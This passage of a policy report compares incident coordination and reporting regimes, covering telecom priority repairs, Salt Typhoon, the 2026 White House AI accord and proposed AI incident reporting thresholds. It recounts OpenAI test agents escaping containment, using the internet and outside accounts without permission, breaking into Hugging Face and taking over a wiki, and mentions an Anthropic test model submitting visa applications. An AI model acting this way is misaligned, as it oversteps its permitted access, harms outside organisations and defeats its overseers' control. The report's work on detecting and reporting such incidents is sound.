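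The government also decided in advance whose lines carriers would repair first. Under the Telecommunications Service Priority programme, which the FCC set up in 1988, organisations such as military bases, hospitals and emergency call centres register their most important circuits and receive a priority level from 1 to 5. After a disaster, carriers restore registered circuits before all others, starting with level 1, so repair crews do not have to decide whether a hospital matters more than an air base. The rules also protect carriers legally, because communications law otherwise forbids them to favour one customer unreasonably over another. A related service gives officials a card and a code that move their calls ahead of others on a congested network.

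In 2000 the NCC also became the telecommunications industry's ISAC, so companies could use it to exchange warnings about cyberattacks as well as reports of cut cables. Most of its procedures still depended on somebody noticing a problem.

### 11 September 2001

The attacks on the World Trade Center destroyed or damaged some of the country's most important telephone equipment. When 7 World Trade Center collapsed late that afternoon, it tore open Verizon's switching building next door, which served much of the financial district. The GAO later put the loss at about 182,000 voice circuits and more than 1.6 million data circuits. Mobile networks in New York and Washington were so congested that many callers could not get through.

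At the NCC, residents and officials already knew each other and had the contacts they needed. They passed on requests for priority repairs, tracked each carrier's remaining capacity, and helped crews get equipment past police lines. According to the NCS, more than nine in ten calls made with its priority cards went through. The New York Stock Exchange reopened on 17 September, six days after the attacks. Much of the credit belongs to Verizon's engineers, who ran cables out of the windows of the damaged building, and to other carriers that lent capacity. Nobody can say how much longer the work would have taken without the NCC.

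The attacks also exposed gaps in the planning. The priority cards gave no advantage on mobile networks, so the government and the carriers built a wireless version, which began in New York and Washington in 2002. Some financial firms had bought backup lines from a second carrier, then discovered that both carriers' cables ran through the same building. Each carrier knew its own routes, but no one had combined that information for the customer. The Federal Reserve later made it easier for important financial firms to register their circuits for priority repair.

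Carriers had strong reasons to cooperate that week because the damage was visible, nobody blamed them for it, and each wanted its customers back. Those conditions did not hold in the next major test, which involved espionage.

### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers working for the Chinese state. They broke into the networks of AT&T, Verizon, Lumen and other US carriers, and took records of who had called whom, when and from where. They intercepted the calls and messages of a much smaller number of people, most of them in government or politics. They also copied information about police wiretaps from systems that a 1994 law requires carriers to maintain. Their targets in 2024 included the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance, who were then running for president and vice president.

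The first useful clues came from the government's own networks. In January 2025 Jen Easterly, then head of CISA, said that the agency's analysts had found the hackers on federal systems before anyone understood that the same hackers were also inside the carriers. CISA treated the case as a separate campaign. Its findings and tips from private companies helped investigators obtain copies of servers that the hackers had rented, which they used to trace the intrusions into the carriers. An FBI official said the bureau began investigating in the late spring and early summer of 2024.

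The public learned of the Salt Typhoon hacking campaign from the *Wall Street Journal* in late September 2024. On 25 October the FBI and CISA confirmed an intrusion into telecommunications networks, and on 13 November they described what the hackers had taken. In December Anne Neuberger, a senior White House cyber official, counted first eight and then nine affected US carriers and said the campaign had probably been going on for one to two years. Cisco, which makes many of the routers involved, later found that the hackers had stayed in one network for more than three years. In August 2025 the US and its allies traced the group's activity back to at least 2019, and the FBI said the group had hit about 200 American organisations.

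One carrier, T-Mobile, did detect the hackers by itself, although by then the carriers knew what to look for. It noticed intruders trying to enter from another provider's network and cut the connection. In November 2024, it said the intruders had not reached customers' calls or messages.

The allied governments reported in 2025 that they had seen the spies succeed with publicly known vulnerabilities but had not seen them use zero-days. Neuberger described a case in which one administrator account had access to more than 100,000 routers. A carrier that installed the patches already available and limited its administrators' access would have been much harder to enter.

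Forty years of partnership did not prevent this, partly because the carriers and the government had built the NCC to deal with outages. An outage sets off alarms and customer complaints, but a spy who copies call records leaves the network running normally, so residents have nothing to report. A joint centre speeds up the response to a problem that someone has found, but it does not make a company search its routers.

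The partnership also gave the government no power to require better security. A carrier could participate fully in the NCC and still leave old routers unpatched, because replacing them cost money and the customers whose records were at risk could not tell whether it had done so. Finally, CISA and private companies each held part of the evidence, and the carriers' own logs would have held more. Despite long-standing channels between them, it took a long time for anyone to connect an intruder on a federal system with one inside a telephone company.

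### An unfinished inquiry and a ruling that lasted ten months

The US Cyber Safety Review Board investigated major cyber incidents and was a rough equivalent of the independent investigators who work out why a plane crashed and publish their findings. Its members were officials and experts from companies, and its 2024 report on an intrusion at Microsoft bluntly criticised the company's mistakes. The board began reviewing Salt Typhoon in December 2024. In January 2025, within a day or so of President Trump's inauguration, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board's, before the board had finished its review.

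Other carriers, and companies in other industries, therefore lost their best chance of getting an independent account of which warnings people missed. The carriers have not provided one, and Senator Maria Cantwell has complained that AT&T and Verizon would not give her outside assessments of their networks' security. The board could not compel anyone to testify, and some of its members worked for companies with an interest in its findings, but nobody else in the government had the job of explaining the whole episode in public.

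In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the FCC turned to regulation, ruling that the 1994 wiretap law already obliged carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. It also proposed requiring them to certify every year that they had a plan for managing cyber risk. In November 2025, under a new chairman, Brendan Carr, the commission voted 2 to 1 to withdraw both. Carr argued that the ruling had misread the law and would not have worked, and that carriers had since agreed to patch faster, restrict access and share more information. Anna Gomez, who voted against the withdrawal, objected that voluntary promises had failed to keep Salt Typhoon out.

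Carr had a point that a general duty to be secure gives an engineer very little guidance. But his alternative relied on the same kind of voluntary cooperation that carriers had practised since 1984, and the commission kept no regular way to check whether they were doing what they had promised.

### Later designs in the United States and Britain

CISA set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) in August 2021 to plan for and respond to cyberattacks with private companies. Its first partners included AT&T, Verizon, Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft. Members mostly work from their own offices, through calls, shared chat channels and joint plans. That makes it easy to add companies, and the collaborative has grown to hundreds of partners. It was useful in December 2021, when attackers began exploiting a flaw in Log4j, free software used in a vast number of products, and companies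 needed to share information quickly. But a company has reason to avoid describing an embarrassing failure in a chat channel with hundreds of others.

The JCDC was also the first of these bodies to write procedures for AI, publishing an *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025. According to CISA, about 150 specialists from government, industry and other countries helped shape it in two exercises hosted by Microsoft and Scale AI. The playbook explains how companies can volunteer information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, what legal protections apply, and what CISA may do with the information. CISA urged partners to build the playbook into their own incident plans.

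A developer could use these procedures to report an incident such as the theft of a model's parameters. They are less suited to reporting that an unreleased model has become much better at breaking into networks, because that is neither an incident nor a flaw in the model. CISA promised to update the playbook regularly, but it came out six days before a change of administration, and the agency lost about a third of its staff during 2025.

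Britain's version is closer to the NCC. Since 2017 the NCSC has run Industry 100, which brings company employees into the agency part-time, often for about a day a week, to work beside its own staff. Their employers still pay them, and they need security clearances. They return to their companies with fresh knowledge of what the government worries about, and the part-time arrangement lets small firms take part even if they could not spare someone for a year. But part-time staff are unlikely to be on duty when an attack begins, especially at night or on a weekend.

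Stephanie Crowe, who heads the Australian Cyber Security Centre, told a conference in Washington that companies sharing information with the government often never hear whether anyone used it. GovCIO Media & Research's *Public-Private Threat Sharing Could Give Defenders an Edge* reports that Australia has worked on giving them feedback and on laws that restrict the use of shared information to security purposes. Company staff based in a joint operations centre can get that feedback by asking the officials they work beside.

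David Imbordino, who runs the cybersecurity directorate of the US National Security Agency (NSA), told the same conference that because attacks now move so fast, the government should share information even when it is less sure of it. Sharing uncertain information is easier with a few people who understand the doubts than in a bulletin to thousands.

### The September 2026 accord and the Super Intelligence Force

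AI developers have no counterpart to the NCC. Since the test incidents of summer 2026, the White House has mostly asked them to police themselves. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a two-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of checks. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team test that monitoring, hire an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

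The first layer covers a kind of accident that had embarrassed several signatories. Companies should ensure their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the copy quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. None of the four layers requires a company to tell the government when its model gets into someone else's system.

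*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) points out that the accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding". Its text states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before, and that the US and China had agreed the previous week to open a channel for handling AI incidents. The US government may therefore have an incident channel with China before it has settled on one with American AI developers.

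On 3 December the White House published dates for the commitments. By the end of the month, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

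The Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Trump announced on 4 October, handles reporting to the government. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. It adopted a charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas of risk, one of which is cybersecurity and critical infrastructure (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

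Emil Michael, a Defense Department undersecretary and a vice chair of the task force, has the job of building a system through which developers would give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) also quotes the task force's leaders warning that "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" would not be tolerated. Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

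They had reason to be impatient. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) recounts the summer's late disclosures, some of which came only after outside researchers had found the incidents. By 12 November, Michael was describing progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information. But a company that is already late may say nothing if it expects to be punished for a late report. The warning would work better if developers knew exactly what to report, to whom and by when.

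CISA has had no visible role in any of this, which worried the experts Geller cited, but it does have some part in the government's AI work. *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026) reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has a pilot project with CISA and the Defense Department on protecting defense infrastructure. Cairncross and Clayton run the task force's working group on the accord, so Cairncross could presumably bring the agency in. But a hospital or water company that has dealt with CISA for years will not know that the new route to the AI developers is through the Pentagon.

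### Which agency a developer should call

The answer currently depends on what the developer has found. The agencies in the table have the most relevant powers or expertise. CAISSI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is the government's model-testing center.

| What the developer has learned | Agency best placed to act | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
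| A customer is using a model to attack a hospital or power company | CISA and the FBI | Warn and help the victim, investigate the attacker |
| An account seems to belong to a foreign intelligence service | The FBI and the NSA | Compare it with classified intelligence |
| An unreleased model is much better at hacking | CAISSI | Test the model and advise other agencies |
| A model has found many unpatched flaws | Gold Eagle | Check them and pass them to the makers |
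| The developer's own model has broken into another company | No settled contact | Depends on who takes the call |

The division causes problems when a single event falls into several rows. An account attacking a hospital may belong to a foreign government and be using a flaw that nobody has patched. The developer would then have to call three or four agencies in the middle of the night, and each might assume that another was dealing with the victim. The empty row also caused the most trouble in 2026.

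Developers should have one agency to call for all of these, but that agency does not need power over everything that follows. When a carrier's resident representative raised a problem at the NCC, officials from several agencies heard it and decided among themselves who would act. AI needs the same division of labor, with one agency receiving every report and the others bound by an agreed list of who is told what, and how soon.

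CISA is the natural agency to run the desk. It already responds to attacks on hospitals, power companies and local governments, it runs the JCDC, and it inherited the NCC. Johnson notes that making AI a critical infrastructure sector under CISA would also give AI companies access to a range of federal services. A serious argument against CISA is that it has lost many of its staff and the White House has so far bypassed it.

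The Defense Department has money, cleared staff and direct access to the NSA. But a developer with customers worldwide may hesitate to send details of their accounts to the military, and the department has no everyday relationship with a town's water company. If Michael's reporting system ends up there, CISA should at least have staff on site who see reports as they arrive. In *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission*, Cilluffo and Sellers (2026) called for clear accountability in federal AI leadership shortly before Trump created the task force. The task force, which has a chair, several vice chairs and a 120-day charter, does not yet provide that accountability.

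Some officials will resist a desk for the opposite reason. Cairncross warned that once the government gets directly involved in AI, it tends to want to "adjust the dials" itself and is hard to stop. A desk would not have to lead to that. Officials at the NCC asked carriers for help and passed on priorities, while the carriers kept running their own networks. The risk would be greater if the same officials decided whether a developer could release its next model, because anything a resident said might then affect that decision. The people who run the desk should therefore have no part in release decisions.

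### A developer desk during an attack

Suppose that on a Saturday night, the staff of a regional hospital group find an intruder who issues commands every few seconds without a break. In a script left on a server, they find an access key to an AI developer's service. They call CISA, whose duty officer takes the key to the developer's resident representative.

In the first hour, the resident would ask the company's misuse team whether the key is real and what the account is doing. The resident could then quickly confirm that an attack was under way and suggest what the model would probably try next. If the developer had no desk at the centre, a hospital technician might be filling in a web form instead. Privacy law may stop the developer from handing over the customer's conversations without a court order, except in emergencies that threaten someone's life, so an FBI agent in the room would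 start the paperwork for one.

By the second hour, someone has to decide whether to close the account. The hospital wants the attack to stop, but investigators may want to watch for longer to learn who is behind it. Settling priorities in advance, as the NCC does, would help. A written rule could require the developer to close the account at once if patients or other members of the public are in danger, and allow investigators to ask for a few hours' delay in other cases. The developer should keep the final decision, because it will have to answer for what its model does in the meantime.

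Over the next few hours, residents from other developers would search for the same payment details or patterns of requests, because the attacker may have opened accounts with several companies or moved to a second one after the first blocked them. CISA would privately call any other targets named in the original account's requests and send technical details to the hospitals' ISAC. Any new vulnerability would go to Gold Eagle and the software's maker.

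From about the sixth hour, the desk would spend more time on repairs. Hospital staff and the security firms they hire might need a model to read logs or check thousands of machines, and could run into usage limits or safeguards that misclassify their work as an attack. Developers could register hospitals, power companies and emergency services in advance for priority access to computing power and to models with fewer restrictions on defensive work. This would be the equivalent of the telephone companies' priority circuits and, like them, would need a sponsor to check who qualifies, to keep attackers from registering.

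By the next morning the attacker may have switched to an open-weight model, and the residents could then only advise on what that model could probably do. They could still write up what the attacker did overnight for the next hospital.

The desk would probably be most useful when no human is behind an attack. After the Hugging Face breach, a duty officer could have sent the times and internet addresses of the intrusion to every resident and asked each company to check its test systems. OpenAI might then have recognised its own agent within hours. It could have shut the test down, told Hugging Face what the agent had touched, and warned the other developers to check their own tests that day.

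The cost would be modest but not trivial for companies of this size. Keeping one seat filled around the clock takes about five people, so six companies would need roughly 30. A cheaper version would have one resident per company at the desk during working hours and another on call. Security clearances would be a bigger obstacle. US clearances generally require citizenship, and many of the people who best understand these models are not citizens, so the desk would need to do most of its work with unclassified information.

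Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum but did not sign the accord, while Nvidia and xAI signed it but do not belong to the Forum. A desk would also need to include all four companies, because an attacker can rent computing power from one company, use another's model and run it on chips from a third.

An intrusion like Salt Typhoon would still be hard for such a desk to catch. A spy who quietly copied a developer's most capable model would cause no outage, so the resident would have nothing to report until someone at the company looked for signs of a breach. The desk can shorten the time between discovery and response, but it can't replace regular searches of developers' systems or make a company disclose what it finds.

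## Compulsory incident reports

A developer desk can deal only with incidents that developers bring to it. In 1992, after telephone carriers had worked beside officials at the NCC for eight years, the FCC began requiring them to report large network failures. Nuclear operators and banks must also report incidents, and California, New York and the European Union have now written reporting rules for AI developers. Most of the AI rules apply only after serious harm. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California decided the incident fell below its law's threshold, and New York's law had not yet taken effect.

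### How outage reports became compulsory

In January 1990 a software fault spread through AT&T's long-distance network and blocked tens of millions of calls in nine hours. In the summer of 1991, faulty signalling software cut off local service in several cities, including Washington and Los Angeles. The FCC had no systematic way to learn about such failures, so in 1992 it ordered landline companies to report the large ones.

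An industry committee reviewed the reports every quarter for common causes. One of the biggest was construction crews cutting buried cables. Carriers responded by marking their cables better and supporting services that builders call before they dig. A single carrier might have blamed its own cut cables on bad luck, but the combined figures showed that the whole industry had the problem.

The 1992 rule did not cover mobile or satellite companies. The FCC first tried voluntary reporting with them, but too few took part and their reports often lacked important details. Patchy reporting makes trends especially hard to spot, because a rise in reports may mean that networks are failing more often or only that more companies are reporting. In 2004 the FCC made reporting compulsory for these companies too, and adopted one measure of an outage's size for every kind of network. It also made the reports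 confidential, after the Department of Homeland Security warned that a public list of weak points would help terrorists.

The reports later helped the FCC correct its reporting rule. One threshold was based on the loss of a type of circuit that had once been standard for heavy traffic. Carriers had since moved that traffic to larger fibre lines, and ten years of data showed a marked increase in reports about minor disruptions (FCC, 2016). The FCC replaced the threshold with one based on a larger circuit.

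### What a reporting rule has to settle

A reporting rule must specify which events trigger a report, when the report is due, what it must contain, and who receives it. Confidentiality rules determine who else may see the report, and limits on its use determine whether, for example, a regulator may fine a company based on it. These choices affect each other. A company can rarely explain the cause of a failure within two hours, so a rule with a short deadline has to accept an incomplete first notice and ask for the rest later.

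The table compares four American rules. The telecommunications column gives the deadlines for most carriers under the current regulations, in eCFR's *Disruptions to Communications*. The last column describes CISA's proposal under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which would cover about 316,000 organisations.

| | Telephone outages (47 CFR Part 4) | Nuclear events (10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73) | Bank cyber incidents (36-hour rule) | Critical infrastructure (CIRCIA) |
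|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 30 minutes and 900,000 user-minutes, with other triggers for emergency lines and key sites | Emergencies, unplanned reactor shutdowns, loss of a safety function and other listed events | Serious disruption, actual or likely, to banking services or a major business line | A substantial cyber incident, or any ransom payment |
| Deadline | 120 minutes, then 72 hours and 30 days | 1, 4 or 8 hours by phone, then 60 days in writing | 36 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours after a ransom payment |
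| Content | Basic facts first, then cause and repair | State of the plant first, then cause, safety consequences and corrective action | No set form | Systems affected, method of attack and any known details of the attacker |
| Recipient | FCC | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | The bank's main federal regulator | CISA |
| Confidentiality | Confidential, but other agencies can apply for access | Mostly public | Confidential | Exempt from public records requests |
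| Main use | Finding trends, restoring service | Emergency response, lessons for other plants | Early warning of trouble that could spread | Warning other likely victims |
| Status | In force, adopted in 2004 | In force since 1984, revision ordered in 2025 | In force since 2022 | Proposed in 2024, still pending |

Reporting deadlines run from different moments. For most nuclear events, the operator has four or eight hours from the event itself, while a carrier has two hours from discovering an outage. A bank's 36 hours begin only when it determines that an incident is serious enough to report, so a bank can postpone the deadline by investigating slowly. The bank regulators accepted this because they wanted to hear only about serious cases, and expected about 150 a year. Under CIRCIA, the deadline would run from when a company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. This deadline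 is harder to postpone and would be a better rule for AI developers.

Two of the four rules may change soon. The government has missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for a final CIRCIA rule. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations within 18 months. The nuclear industry had already asked the NRC in 2018 to drop the phone calls for non-emergency events.

Nuclear operators must report some events that caused no harm, such as a fault that could have disabled a safety system. Operators and the NRC treat these as precursor events, from which other plants can learn. The telephone rule has no similar requirement for spying such as Salt Typhoon's.

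### The outage threshold, worked through

User-minutes are the length of an outage in minutes multiplied by the number of users it could affect. In the FCC's example, a 30-minute outage that could affect 30,000 users comes to 900,000 user-minutes, which is exactly the reporting threshold, so the carrier must report it. A 20-minute outage that could affect 60,000 users comes to 1.2 million user-minutes, but the carrier need not report it because it lasted less than 30 minutes.

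A carrier must report an outage if it lasts at least 30 minutes and the number of users affected multiplied by its length in minutes is at least 900,000. In a small town with 5,000 users, an outage would have to last three hours before the carrier had to report it. The general rule would not require a report if a million people lost service for 29 minutes.

Under the half-hour minimum, carriers don't have to report every fault that their equipment or staff quickly repair, but some large, short failures also go unreported. For longer outages, the rule multiplies duration by the number of users, so it covers both a brief outage in a city and a long one in the countryside. Carriers can calculate this product quickly because the rule counts all users whom the outage could affect, whether or not they tried to make a call, and a carrier can look up how many working numbers the broken equipment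 serves.

Carriers must report a 30-minute outage that could affect a major military base, an important airport or a nuclear plant, however few users it involves. When an outage affects an emergency call centre, the carrier must tell the centre as well as the FCC.

### A measure for AI incidents

User-minutes are a reasonable measure because the trouble an outage causes grows fairly steadily with the number of people cut off and the time they wait. The closest equivalent for AI would be agent-hours, the number of AI agents working outside their permitted environment multiplied by the hours they spend there. But the damage from a break-in doesn't grow as steadily with agent-hours, since one agent can copy a customer database in a minute and a thousand could spend a day reading public web pages without harming anyone.

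A better measure would be the number of outside organisations whose systems a model has entered without permission. A developer can usually find this number in its logs, without estimating the cost of the damage or working out the model's goal. One organisation should be enough to require a report, much as a phone outage at a nuclear plant is reportable however few phones it affects, and there should be no minimum duration. The developer should also have to tell that organisation directly, as phone carriers tell emergency call centres about outages that affect them.

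Agent-hours could still be useful for incidents inside a developer's own network, where a test model may break many small rules without doing any harm. The developer would report once the total passed a set threshold, or immediately if an agent gained administrator privileges or disabled the monitoring. Officials would have to revise the threshold often, since a faster model can do more in an hour. The FCC took more than a decade to replace its outdated circuit threshold, and a delay that long would span several generations of AI models.

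A reporting threshold based on financial losses or injuries would work badly, because nobody knows the total when the first notice is due. It would also exclude intrusions that did little damage only because the victim caught them early.

### What companies object to

Companies worry that a compulsory report will be used as evidence against them. Their lawyers may write as little as the rule allows, or report every trivial fault so that nobody can accuse the company of hiding one. The companies have some reason to worry. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the complaint cites OpenAI's own statement to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

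Legislators can reduce this fear without giving companies immunity. CIRCIA would stop regulators from basing a penalty on a report alone, though they could still act on evidence they found elsewhere. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the European Commission, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A short first notice also helps, because the company has to give only basic facts and can leave the question of cause until it has investigated. Some lawyers will still be cautious, but even a vague notice helps victims more if it arrives the same day than a frank one would two months later.

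A more practical complaint is that companies may have to report the same incident more than once. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, run by 22 agencies. A bank under attack may have to send similar facts to several of them, each with its own definitions and deadline. Under CIRCIA, one report can count for two agencies if they agree to share it and their requirements are similar enough. California can similarly accept a federal reporting standard for AI in place of its own, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, but no such standard exists yet.

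Reports are also a waste of effort if nobody reads them. The European unit that supervises the most advanced AI models had 36 people when it gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, The Next Web reported. Narrow reporting criteria keep the number of reports small, and officials who must publish what they learn from the reports have to read them.

Published incident data will be harder to anonymize for AI developers than for telephone companies. An agency with access to the FCC's outage reports may publish totals only if they combine data from at least four companies and readers can't identify any of them. There are so few frontier AI developers that readers could still identify one from a total covering four.

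### Reporting duties for AI developers

In July 2025, only China and the European Union required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed that September with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The act gives developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must instead tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, according to the California Legislature's text.

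Only a very narrow set of incidents must be reported. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists theft of or tampering with a model's parameters that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". According to Mayer Brown (2025), a model evading its developer's control can count as such a risk, but only if the harm involved is on a huge scale. An analysis for the California State Assembly put the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

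SB 53 also requires a report, even if no one is injured, when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out that behaviour are exempt. This is the closest the law comes to the nuclear rule on faults that could have disabled a safety system, but a developer has to make several difficult judgements before it knows whether it must report.

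Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymized yearly summary of the reports, according to McGuireWoods (2025).

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's financial regulator, compared with 15 days in California. But amendments in early 2026 brought the act's definitions close to California's, so New York will probably learn about mostly the same few incidents sooner than California does.

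The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed and Meta has not, gives developers two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harm. These deadlines are short enough to be useful, and the longer one for a death makes some sense, because it may take time to establish whether a model contributed.

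Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order corrections and fine a developer €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The duty to report took effect a year earlier.

Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, has a much better trigger. It defines an AI safety incident as an event that "materially increases" the risk that an AI system will endanger life, health, property or the environment, so an event can qualify before anyone is hurt. But the incident database it would create would rely on voluntary reports to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the government's model-testing center.

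NIST would have a year to set up the database. NIST would publish descriptions of incidents without naming those affected, unless they agreed to be named, and would have to consult the developer before publishing anything about a safety incident. The FCC's experience with mobile companies suggests that developers would leave out some incidents and that nobody could tell which. Combining Warner's definition with a compulsory deadline would fix much of this, though "materially" would still need examples, which the bill requires NIST to write within 180 days.

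### Who learned about the Hugging Face incident, and when

In late May 2026 a team at OpenAI noticed test agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. The managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand that this behavior was significant. By 11 July the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's computers. Hugging Face detected and stopped them, and on 16 July it announced the break-in without knowing whose agents they were.

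OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates both the company's notice to Hugging Face and its public statement to 21 July. Hugging Face therefore waited ten days to learn who was responsible, but only one of those days came after OpenAI had made the connection.

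By then OpenAI had also notified the maker of a program its models had exploited (OpenAI, 2026). A week later it disclosed that the models had used accounts on four other services during the incident, and said it was notifying the owners. The July statement and its updates do not mention a report to any US agency. The FBI declined to comment (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*).

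A European Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. For OpenAI, that means by 21 July, well within the code's five-day limit if the five days began when its staff made the connection.

It is less clear that European law required this report. The duty applies to models on the market, and the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype OpenAI never meant to release, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, copying some private test data. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. If the next escape involves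 only unreleased models, the AI Office may have to rely on the developer to report it voluntarily.

How serious the incident was is also debatable. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in a database of incidents classified by machine, counts it as a disruption of critical infrastructure. Under the European code, such a disruption could shorten the reporting deadline from five days to two, but only if it was serious and irreversible, which this one does not appear to have been.

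*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California decided the incident fell below SB 53's threshold. Nobody was hurt, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. The law's reporting trigger for deceptive models might have applied, since the agents got around OpenAI's controls, but someone would have had to show that they did so by deception and that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. That bill would have required developers to report within 72 hours any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no harm followed.

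New York's law was not yet in force. Even with a final rule, CIRCIA would not have helped much, because it requires reports from the organisation that suffers an attack. Hugging Face might have had to report the break-in to CISA, but it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI might have had to report what its agents did to its own network, though CISA's proposal was not really written for such cases. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concluded within weeks that the United States needed better requirements for sharing such information.

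A rule requiring a report within 24 hours when an incident affects at least one outside organisation would have covered this one. It would not have made OpenAI's notice to Hugging Face much faster, since OpenAI sent that a day after making the connection. But it would have required OpenAI to tell a US agency at the same time, and the agency could then have warned other companies. The rule would probably have helped more after Gemini's test intrusions in May, provided that Google or Irregular had recognised them in time to warn other developers before the agents reached Hugging Face.

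A second trigger, for incidents inside a developer's own network, might have helped OpenAI too. Someone would have had to add up the agents' activity in May and June and pass the figures to the people responsible for reporting. Those people might then have told the managers handling the July security problem that it was part of something larger.

Without a duty to report, state officials had to ask for information after the event. Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California opened an investigation in September and soon issued a subpoena. California complains in its lawsuit that OpenAI answered with public blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen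 messages. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. The suit relies on general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Four months after the incident, the two sides were still arguing about how much OpenAI had to disclose.

In August, OpenAI urged California to pass a stricter law requiring developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems, and to secure those models better. A year earlier, it had lobbied against SB 53. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an expert who suspects that OpenAI also wants to burden smaller competitors, which would find the monitoring harder to afford.

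The proposal makes sense whatever OpenAI's motives, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. When OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki in a separate incident, outside researchers found them before the company did, and OpenAI filed a European report afterwards. Telecommunications carriers usually notice their own outages, but an AI agent in someone else's network can go unnoticed, so a reporting deadline for AI developers will achieve little unless they are also required to look for such incidents.

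## Inspection by peers in nuclear power

An incident report does little good if its lesson doesn't reach other operators. Eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the worst in American commercial nuclear power, operators at another plant had dealt with nearly the same fault. Engineers and officials knew about it, but the operators at Three Mile Island did not. After the accident, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which spreads such lessons and sends engineers from one company to inspect another's plants. Several proposals for AI now use INPO as a model.

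### A stuck valve in Ohio

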